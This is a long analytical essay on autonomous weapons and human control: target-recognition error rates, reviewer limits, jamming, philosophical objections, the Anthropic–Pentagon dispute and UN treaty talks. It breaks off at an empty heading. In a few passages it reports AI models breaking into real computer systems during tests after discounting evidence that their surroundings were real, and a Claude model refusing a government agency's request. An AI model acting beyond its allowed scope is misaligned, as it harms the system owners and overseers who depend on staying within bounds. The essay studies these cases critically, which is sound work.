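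Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a data link for sharing information about aircraft had failed for about three hours earlier that evening. The *Gettysburg* crew wrongly believed that the link and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working properly. An operator who does not know a source has failed may take a missing friendly marking as a sign of an enemy. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025).

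### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a later check caught an error that began with AI, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a report circulated in the US military that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

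An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

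Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

The account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear what prompted officials to look again. The case is weak evidence about how well machines recognise targets from images, because it involved a boarding and the software was interpreting intelligence about cargo. It is better evidence about human review, because the standard format made the chatbot's conclusion look like ordinary intelligence, and the people who received the report acted on it until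 somebody asked where it came from.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. He quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, who says that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

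### How much review can add

In the earlier example, a weapon watching 10,000 vehicles correctly reported 95 military vehicles and wrongly reported 198 civilian ones, a precision of 32%. To calculate how a reviewer would affect precision, suppose the weapon may strike only the vehicles that the reviewer approves.

A careful reviewer who judges independently of the software rejects 90% of the false reports and approves 95% of the real ones. That leaves about 90 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so precision rises to about 82%. A hurried reviewer who trusts the software rejects only 20% of the false reports and approves 99% of the real ones. About 94 military vehicles and 158 civilian ones remain, so precision is only about 37%.

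The careful reviewer's result depends heavily on the reviewer's mistakes being independent of the software's. Suppose half of the 198 civilian vehicles are trucks of the same model as the army's, and the reviewer sees only the image that the software used. The reviewer cannot tell these 99 trucks from army trucks and approves 95% of them too. If the reviewer still rejects 90% of the other 99 false reports, about 104 civilian vehicles remain among the approved targets, and precision is about 46%.

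| Review | Military vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Careful and independent | about 90 | about 20 | 82% |
| Careful, but half the false reports look like army trucks | about 90 | about 104 | 46% |
| Hurried | about 94 | about 158 | 37% |

To get close to the 82%, a reviewer needs time, separate information and the authority to refuse.

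One person would need about 1 hour and 40 minutes to review the 293 reports at 20 seconds each, the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each target marked by Lavender. At five minutes each, the review would take more than 24 hours, and most of the vehicles would have moved by then. An army could use more reviewers, but it has to train them first. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, says that targeting declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the work, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

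Extra time helps little if the reviewer looks only at the data the software has already used. The US strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system, though Maven's role remains unclear. An officer who checks a target against the same outdated data will find no discrepancy. A recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the town could expose the mistake.

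The best-known successful review also depended on knowledge from outside the system. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, an expectation that did not come from the satellite data. The case shows what a person can add when a machine gives misleading information, but not how often other officers would have done the same.

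Information also has to reach the person who decides. In February 2010, a US drone crew in Afghanistan watched a convoy for more than three hours. Analysts studying the same video reported seeing children, but the drone crew did not pass this on to the troops who decided to attack. Helicopters then fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties, according to CNA. The pilots stopped when they saw people running away in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear, and radioed that they might have hit civilians.

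Reviewers who aren't free to refuse a target add little, however well they recognise targets. If an officer has to justify every refusal in writing but can approve a target with one click, the officer will probably approve more doubtful targets. Training crews to trust the system, as Patriot crews were trained to do, can have the same effect without any formal rule.

Software can also check for human mistakes. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest tools that alert crews to civilians they may miss while concentrating on a target, and that warn them when they may be following a different vehicle from the one they first identified. After examining the Kabul strike, they conclude that such tools might have helped to avert it. However, crews may ignore a correct alert if they have become used to false ones.

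### When the link fails

To review a weapon's choices during an attack, a person needs a connection that can deliver the images and return an answer before the weapon strikes. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, delays and unstable signals among the difficulties of using robots in harsh military conditions. An enemy can cause all three by jamming. If only a small, blurred picture gets through, the reviewer may have less detail to work from than the software on board has.

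The designers also have to decide what the weapon does when it gets no answer. Suppose jamming blocks the careful, independent reviewer's answers to 40% of the reports. If the weapon goes ahead without an answer, it attacks about 92 military vehicles and 91 civilian ones, and precision drops from 82% to about 50%. If it holds fire, precision stays at 82%, but it attacks only about 54 of the 95 military vehicles it found.

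Holding fire when the operator can't answer protects civilians, but it also lets the enemy protect its trucks with a jammer. The more effective the jamming, the stronger the army's incentive to let the weapon strike without the operator's answer.

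## Would better technology remove the need for human judgement?

An army would not need the operator's answer if the onboard software could tell the trucks apart. Detectors keep improving. If they improve enough, the argument's second premise, that machines cannot recognise targets reliably in war, will become false.

### The expiry objection

Philosophers call an objection contingent if it depends on facts that may change. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, criticises the case made by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, as contingent. The campaign argued on its website that fully autonomous weapons would not meet the requirements of the laws of war. The post asks whether sufficiently advanced weapons might be safer and morally better than soldiers. If they were, anyone who opposed them only because of their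 mistakes would no longer have a reason to do so.

The prospect of better technology does not weaken the case for human control today. A council is right to close a weak bridge to lorries even if engineers will strengthen it next year. But because the technology may improve, present error rates cannot justify a permanent ban.

The premises may also stop being true at different times. Suppose a supplier delivers software that wrongly flags only one civilian truck in 100,000. The second premise would then be false, but nobody would know it yet. The army would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure even to show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. Until then, a commander would have little more reason to trust the new software than the old.

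### How long each limit may last

Poor images, missing training data and weak onboard computers are the limits that better technology is most likely to reduce. If a truck is 25 pixels long in one camera's image, a camera with twice the resolution shows it 50 pixels long and gives the software four times as many pixels to work with. Armies are collecting more footage, chips are getting faster, and developers can train a small network to imitate a large one. An argument for human control based only on these limits would probably soon be out of date.

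Training data for rare events is harder to collect. Enabled Intelligence's planned collection from Ukraine is 500,000 hours of footage. If a drone films a surrender once in every 10,000 hours, the collection would contain about 50 surrenders, spread over different seasons, uniforms and gestures. Doubling the collection would add only another 50. Actors and simulators can supply more examples, but only of the kinds of surrender that somebody has thought of.

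Better technology may never eliminate recognition errors, because enemies adapt. By the time engineers have retrained the software to recognise one disguise, the enemy may be using another. Faster retraining shortens this delay, perhaps to hours, but the first weapons to encounter a new disguise will still not have been trained on it. The first soldiers to encounter it will be unprepared too, so this is a weaker reason for preferring human judgement than it may seem.

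No sensor on a weapon can detect certain facts, such as what a thief plans to do with stolen guns. Better technology will not remove this limit, but the limit is a reason for human control only if the person can learn something that the machine can't.

### Duties that only people can have

Other arguments for human control would hold however accurate weapons became, because the law places its duties on people. Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and somebody would still have to decide to use a weapon and answer for the result.

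This leaves open how much that person must check. An officer who accepts a trusted scout's report of tanks in a wood has not seen the tanks, but may still have done everything feasible to verify them. A commander could perhaps rely on a thoroughly tested weapon in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the scout reports before the officer decides, while the weapon finds its target after the commander has decided. Still, a better weapon gives the commander stronger grounds for believing that whatever it strikes will be a lawful target. The law's focus on people therefore guarantees a human decision without guaranteeing that someone will look at every target.

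The ICRC also appeals to the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause keeps civilians and fighters under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". On this view, even a weapon that passed every test of accuracy could be unacceptable. The ICRC reported in 2018 that opinion polls suggested people generally opposed autonomous weapons, and opposed them more strongly than remote-controlled ones. It also acknowledged a dispute over whether the clause is a binding legal standard or an ethical guideline.

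An appeal to public conscience does not depend on error rates, but it can also lose its force. The ICRC itself notes that societies' views of what is acceptable in war change. People who get used to driverless cars may object less to autonomous weapons, or a massacre by a malfunctioning swarm may turn them against such weapons permanently.

### Would armies have to use better machines?

Some writers expect machines to surpass soldiers and would then allow the machines to take over. Arkin's comparison of machines with soldiers suggests this view. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes further and argues that the values behind the rule of law require people to hand over the making, administering and enforcing of law to machines, including, by implication, the law of war.

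One argument for a duty to use autonomous weapons when they are more accurate is that this would protect civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to choose weapons that keep civilian harm low. If an army had an autonomous weapon that achieved the same military result with fewer mistakes, sending a less accurate human crew would be hard to defend.

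Another argument for autonomous weapons is that they could protect the army's own soldiers. In a 2010 article on drones, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that nobody should order a person to take a potentially lethal risk if a safer means would do the job as well and as justly. The same reasoning would favour an autonomous weapon over a crew at the front. It would favour one over a remotely piloted drone only where remote control doesn't work.

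*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, defends the more modest position that states should not ban the weapons, at least for now. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* also takes possible moral gains seriously. It rejects a ban, which it says the major powers would never accept, and calls for norms instead because armies are delegating the decision to kill.

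### Objections meant to outlast the technology

Strawser also co-wrote the best-known attempt to find an objection to autonomous weapons that would still hold as the technology improved. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) considered the existing arguments inadequate and proposed two of their own. Most of the existing arguments depended on the technology's current shortcomings, and some would also have condemned technology that few people object to, such as driverless cars.

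Purves and colleagues' first argument is that nobody can write morality down as a complete set of rules. Even someone who believes in a general moral principle needs judgement to apply it. John Stuart Mill, who held such a principle, accepted that every rule of conduct has exceptions. Purves and colleagues conclude that if machines can only follow rules, more computing power will not enable them to exercise moral judgement.

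Purves and colleagues' second argument grants that a machine might always strike the right target. They compare it with a racist soldier who kills only lawful targets but does so out of hatred. Many people would think it wrong to send such a soldier to war, even though the same people would have died anyway. Purves and colleagues conclude that it matters whether someone kills for the right reasons, and they think an autonomous weapon cannot act for reasons at all.

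This argument does not depend on error rates, but the weapon's lack of reasons matters only if the weapon, and not the commander, chooses whom to kill. Nobody expects a bullet to have good reasons, because the reasons that count are those of the person who fired it, and the commander who launches an autonomous weapon has reasons too. The claim that the weapon chooses is more plausible when it searches a town for days than when it is sent against a particular column of tanks. Also, part of the worry about choosing the racist soldier is that he may kill civilians as soon as nobody is watching, which is a worry about his future conduct rather than his reasons.

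Purves and colleagues think their objection always counts seriously against the weapons, but that other reasons can outweigh it, so they do not claim that it justifies an absolute ban. One such reason would be that the weapons were morally much better than soldiers because they made fewer mistakes. Performance therefore still matters on their view, but being slightly better than a soldier would not be enough.

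Philosophers have continued to look for stronger arguments against autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a soldier whether a machine or a person kills them. They also ask whether the usual objections apply equally to long-distance weapons guided by people. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted, but still defends the intuition that something is ethically wrong with it.

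### Is judgement beyond computation?

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but argues that they cannot replace people in close combat on the ground. He rejects the idea, which he attributes to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among others, that more data and computing power will remove this limit, writing that "AI computes; it does not judge." *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) similarly argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them.

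Neural networks learn from examples, as people partly do, and not from a complete set of rules. Morality may well be impossible to write down as rules, but that no longer shows that a machine cannot learn to make the right choices. Anyone who argues that it cannot needs a further reason. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) discusses one such reason, the plausible claim that robots will lack empathy and other capacities that are indispensable when people make moral decisions.

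It is also unclear what evidence would count against Ramos's claim. If "judging" means having certain experiences or understanding, a machine might lack it and still never hit a civilian, and the claim would belong with the objection about right reasons. If "judging" means making good decisions in confusing situations, the claim is a prediction about performance, which results can refute.

"It only computes" is not a safe reason to expect a machine to fail at a task, and predictions based on it have a poor record. As of late 2026, general AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and complete software projects that would take a skilled person days. Many people would have said that much of this work requires judgement, because it involves choosing a promising approach and noticing when it has failed.

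However, these successes do not show that a munition can judge who is surrendering. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. Success with one type of AI may likewise not carry over to another. A system working on a theorem can make a thousand attempts in a data centre, check each proof and discard those that fail. A munition makes one irreversible attempt, with a small chip and perhaps no radio link, while the enemy tries to deceive it and nobody on board can check its answer.

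Capable models can also misread the situation they are in. In 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. People make this mistake too, as the *Vincennes* crew did when they interpreted an airliner as part of the attack they expected, but the case shows that a model can be very good at a task and still judge poorly whether it should be doing it.

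### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, over the reliability of AI in weapons. In July 2025 Anthropic had won an agreement worth up to $200 million to help the department use AI. Its terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

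Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 26 February 2026) that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that the weapons would need proper oversight and guardrails, "which don't exist today". He also wrote that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

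Amodei's version of the argument from recognition is explicitly temporary. He did not object to machines killing people as such, and by his reasoning the restriction should end once the systems are good enough. His statement is some evidence about current technology, because a developer knows its models' failures better than outsiders do and Anthropic risked losing a large customer by making it. But the statement includes no error rates or tests, and it concerns large general-purpose models, so it provides little evidence about small detectors trained to find tanks.

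The department's reply was mostly about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's abilities, but said other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* reports that a spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The department still wanted Claude for all lawful purposes.

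Anthropic had offered exceptions for particular scenarios, such as defence against a hypersonic missile or a drone swarm. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years, SecurityWeek reports. This is a fair objection to having a supplier approve uses one at a time. It does not answer Amodei's claim about reliability, and a department cannot have tested a system for uses it cannot foresee.

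On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a business from defence contracts. On 27 August the District Court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though the department could still choose another supplier. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

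The San Francisco court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. A model may still refuse a request by itself, as the commercial version of Claude did at a US health agency in 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

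The rulings concern free speech, fair procedure and the secretary's powers over procurement. They do not settle whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or who has to prove it.

### Who has to prove what

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapon. The army and its suppliers hold the test data, so outsiders usually cannot show that a weapon is unreliable even if it is. The law also requires caution, as an attacker has to verify the target and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

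Requiring proof of reliability before a weapon is used can keep out one that is better than soldiers. Suppose an army requires 3,000 trials without a failure. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 encounters has only a 5% chance of passing. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance, so about a quarter of these better weapons would fail the test, and civilians might die in attacks by less accurate crews. More testing reduces this risk. If the army runs about 4,700 trials and allows one failure, the worse weapon still has a 5% chance of passing, but the better one's chance rises to about 92%.

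The next choice is how good the weapon must be. If soldiers wrongly attacked one in every 100 civilian vehicles they assessed, about 300 trials without a failure would show that a weapon was no worse. Showing that it was ten times better would take about 3,000 such trials. But nobody has published a reliable error rate for soldiers, so a rule that required a weapon only to be "as good as a soldier" would give testers no number to test against.

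Someone who cares only about the number of civilians killed might accept any improvement on soldiers. Even for that person, the error rate per decision can mislead, because machines may make far more decisions. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 decisions to attack and 1% are wrong, which gives 10 wrongful attacks. If cheap autonomous weapons make 20,000 such decisions and only 0.2% are wrong, they carry out 40 wrongful attacks, four times as many despite an error rate one-fifth as high. The machines may also achieve much more militarily, so the comparison has to include what soldiers and machines each achieve. A demanding standard of reliability also leaves a margin for errors that the trials missed and that every copy of the software would share.

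States could write a fixed rule now or one that relaxes as the weapons prove reliable. A fixed rule is easier to check and harder to argue away in wartime. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty, for example, bans anti-personnel mines with no exception for a future mine that could tell a soldier from a farmer. If such a mine ever worked, the ban would mean losing the protection it could provide, but the treaty's supporters may think a clear rule is worth that loss.

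A government can drop its own rule on human judgement before the technology improves. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the Pentagon apparently did this in a January 2026 memo, dropping a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The organisation links the change to a drive for faster adoption of AI, not to any proof that the weapons had become reliable.

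A rule tied to performance avoids banning a weapon that would save lives, but it has to specify what counts as proof. Amodei's statement named no test that would end Anthropic's restriction, so the department could not know what would satisfy the company. This would be harder between states, which would have to agree on the test conditions and repeat the trials after every software update. They would also have to let somebody they all trust see the results, and few armies would willingly show an enemy where their weapons fail.

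## Which forms of control answer which limits?

An army that cannot prove its munition reliable everywhere can still restrict where and how it is used, so human control does not have to mean that an officer approves every shot. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts the available measures into controls on the weapon's settings, on its surroundings, and through its operators. It concludes that armies need to combine all three.

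### Four kinds of control

The simplest restriction is on the types of target. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass along a road, and the 100 military ones include 10 tanks. A munition designed to detect army trucks will misidentify many civilian trucks. If its target profile covers only tanks, it might detect 95% of them and wrongly flag one civilian vehicle in 2,000, perhaps a tracked excavator. It would then flag about 10 tanks and 5 civilian vehicles, so about a third of its detections would still be wrong.

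Limits on place, duration and number of strikes restrict the attack itself. If the commander confines the same munition to a stretch of road with the 10 tanks and only 500 civilian vehicles, the expected number of false reports falls from about 5 to 0.25, and about 97% of its reports are correct. The commander can choose a stretch with little civilian traffic or close the road to civilians.

A time limit keeps the commander's information from going out of date. Suppose the road is free of civilians at launch, but there is a 10% chance each hour that a refugee convoy arrives. The chance that a convoy arrives while the munition is searching is 10% for a one-hour search, 47% for six hours and 92% for a whole day.

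A cap on the number of strikes limits how many wrong targets a weapon can hit, but it does not make any single strike more accurate. In the original truck example, where only 32% of the weapon's reports are right, a cap of three strikes means it hits about two civilian vehicles instead of 198. The cap also gives people a chance to discover a systematic mistake before the weapon repeats it all day.

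Under supervision, a weapon strikes unless a person stops it, whereas under approval it strikes only if a person agrees. The difference matters most when that person is busy. Suppose three munitions signal their targets at the same time, 20 seconds before they would strike, and one officer needs 15 seconds to check each target. The officer can check only one in time. The other two munitions would strike unchecked targets under supervision but hold fire under approval.

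Requiring an officer's approval also turns the weapon's software into a decision support system. The officer will catch few errors without time, separate information and the authority to refuse.

### Matching controls to failures

No single control deals with every weakness in machine recognition.

| Failure | Control that addresses it | What that control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low base rate: few of the objects in view are targets | Use only where there is little or no civilian traffic; targets that few civilian objects resemble | Civilians may arrive after launch, and few places on land stay empty |
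| New conditions: weather, terrain or equipment differs from the tests | Use only in tested conditions, for a short time; new tests after each change | Nobody may have thought to test for the condition that matters |
| Unclear status: the sensor data does not show whether a person or object is protected | No people as targets; only objects that are military by nature; otherwise approval of each attack | Tank crews can surrender, and an approving officer may know no more than the software |
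| Unequal error: mistakes fall mostly on one group | Separate tests for each group; no use where a group with a high error rate lives | Testers may overlook a group, or lack reliable answers about who was a civilian |
| Deception: decoys, camouflage or altered appearance | A check against a separate source; a cap on strikes | Decoys fool people too, and the enemy may jam the link |
| Unpredictability: nobody can foresee what will set the weapon off | No use if the effects are unforeseeable; otherwise firm limits on area, time and number of strikes | Inside those limits, the weapon may still strike anything |

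Supervision is most useful as a second safeguard against these failures, rather than the main one, because a supervisor has to notice an error before stopping it. A person watching the road could stop a munition when a refugee convoy comes into view, even if nobody foresaw the convoy at launch.

A munition's fuel sets a firm limit on its range, but a boundary set in software is less reliable. If the munition finds its position from satellite signals and the enemy sends false ones, it may leave the permitted area while its software still calculates that it is inside. An army that relies on such a boundary therefore has to test it under jamming and deception, just as it tests target recognition.

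### Ship guns, vehicle protection and mines

Existing defensive weapons combine several of these controls. Guns such as the Phalanx protect ships against missiles, and active protection systems protect tanks by detecting incoming rockets or missiles and firing at them before they hit. The ICRC notes that many autonomous weapons have human supervisors and stay in a fixed place.

In these systems, the target profile is the main protection for civilians, because hardly anything civilian moves like an incoming missile. The danger zone is also small and moves with the vehicle, although the blast from an interceptor could hurt someone standing nearby. Supervision adds some protection, but the crew may have only seconds to intervene.

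The Patriot shootdowns show that defensive weapons can still kill the wrong people when the sky is full of friendly aircraft and the crew expects missiles. The safety record of a defensive weapon therefore depends partly on where the army uses it. That record is also little evidence of how safe a munition that searches a town for trucks would be, because trucks are not distinctive targets and a town is not empty.

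An anti-personnel mine lacks nearly all of these controls. Its target profile covers anyone who steps on it, it may keep working for years after the war, and nobody monitors or can stop an individual explosion. States first tried to add the missing controls. The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons generally requires armies either to fence, mark and monitor a field of anti-personnel mines or to use mines that disable themselves.

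The standards for self-disabling mines in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons show what a time limit can achieve. At most 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 could therefore leave up to 1,000 live mines after a month and 10 after four months. During the first month, a mine would be as dangerous to a farmer as an ordinary one. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty then banned anti-personnel mines completely for the states that joined.

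### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Those could be used only against military objectives by nature, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. States would also have to limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and ensure that a person can supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off. Where necessary, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

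The ban proposed in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) covers any weapon that would be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any target profile that represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine. A munition that attacks tanks would remain permissible even though people sit inside them, because its target profile represents the vehicle.

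If machines became better at recognizing surrender, the case for banning weapons that target people would weaken, but the ICRC also gives reasons for a ban that do not depend on the technology. It argues that police forces might adopt these weapons, even though human rights law permits force only as a last resort, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them.

Under the ICRC's rules, armies would lose some potentially lawful uses of these weapons. A munition could not search for ordinary trucks carrying troops, even on a desert road that only the enemy army used. An army could still attack those trucks, but a person would have to select them.

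### Directive 3000.09

The United States takes a more flexible approach in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The policy requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, US representatives at the UN talks preferred this standard to fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. A commander might meet the standard by approving each strike, or by deciding that a weapon is safe to activate in a certain area.

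The 2023 version of the directive is more specific about testing. It requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, which addresses both new conditions and deception. It also requires a weapon to stop or request further instructions from its operator if it cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt.

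These duties make failures easier to find, but they set no maximum error rate and do not rule out people as targets. They also depend on officials who answer to the department that wants the weapon. An outsider cannot tell from the word "appropriate" whether a munition that wrongly identifies 2% of civilian trucks as targets would pass.

The status of the human judgement requirement became uncertain in 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, a January memo apparently dropped it, yet in September the US delegation in Geneva praised the UN expert group for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law of war. The dispute over definitions also continued. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions, which suggests that it had not yet done so.

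### The UN expert group's report

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the report's contents at a later meeting. The report, which is not binding, sets out elements that a future instrument could contain, including a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

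Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the final session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), states debated a proposal to change the order to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the earlier phrase might be read as requiring people to control a weapon continuously. It argued that people can also exercise judgement during design, mission planning and activation. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

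Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Bangladesh, by contrast, warned that letting people exercise control "directly or indirectly" could reduce their involvement to a remote formality.

The ICRC agreed that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The remaining disagreement was about which measures are compulsory. The ICRC wanted all the measures in the draft to apply to every autonomous weapon, with details that vary by case, while Canada argued that they were neither existing legal obligations nor a list states had to follow in full.

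Even the ICRC's reading would leave states much freedom, because the draft gave no maximum area or duration. One army might limit its munition to one square kilometre for an hour and another to 1,000 square kilometres for a week, and both could argue that they had limited the weapon in place and time. The ICRC also asked states to restore the explicit limit on the number of engagements from earlier drafts.

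The final negotiations weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. States also removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations. The organisation blames some states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support.

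The cuts matter most for failures that a commander cannot correct on the day of an attack. Choosing an emptier road, for example, does not fix a detector that relies on mud. The July 2026 draft had required states to ensure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable. Some of that idea survives. The chair told the later meeting that the risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

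Another gap concerns who can change the limits after launch. In its comments on the draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep a measure ensuring that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters. After the adoption, France said that the elements still missing included limits on the system making such changes itself. Without these limits, a commander could restrict a munition to tanks for one hour, but its software could still add trucks or extend the search.

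The group's characterisation of autonomous weapons also affects which attacks the elements cover. Before the adoption, the chair explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose only a category of target, rather than a specific group they have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. On that reading, a drone sent against any tank in a valley is covered, but one sent against a tank column the attackers have already found may not be.

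### Why states disagree about a treaty

The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. They gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Treaty supporters had wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to a phrase about prohibitions and restrictions. Both had disappeared by half past three on the last morning. Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers the result a victory for Russia and the United States, while the Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward".

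Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, Jurist reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Many supporters argue that states wrote the existing law without automated targeting decisions in mind. At the September meeting, Austria said that shared rules would prevent many national interpretations from undermining the law, and that more discussion without a clear aim would not resolve the remaining disputes. South Africa argued that after more than ten years of talks, anything less than a negotiating mandate was hard to justify.

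Russia said that existing law fully applies and saw no convincing case for further preventive bans or restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own methods. It also argued that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian benefits. The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. In September it said that experts needed more time to clarify how the law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also proposed that states share information about their practice.

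India warned against stigmatising new technology or obstructing legitimate research, and pointed out that states face different security threats. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

Existing law already applies, but that leaves open whether states need new rules. The ICRC and the United States both accept the ban on indiscriminate attacks, yet they can still disagree about whether a commander who activates a munition has done enough to verify its future targets. A treaty could settle that question, or set limits that are easier to check, such as a ban on target profiles that represent people. Voluntary exchanges of information could improve testing and reveal useful safeguards, but a state could withhold its most embarrassing results.

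### What control costs an army

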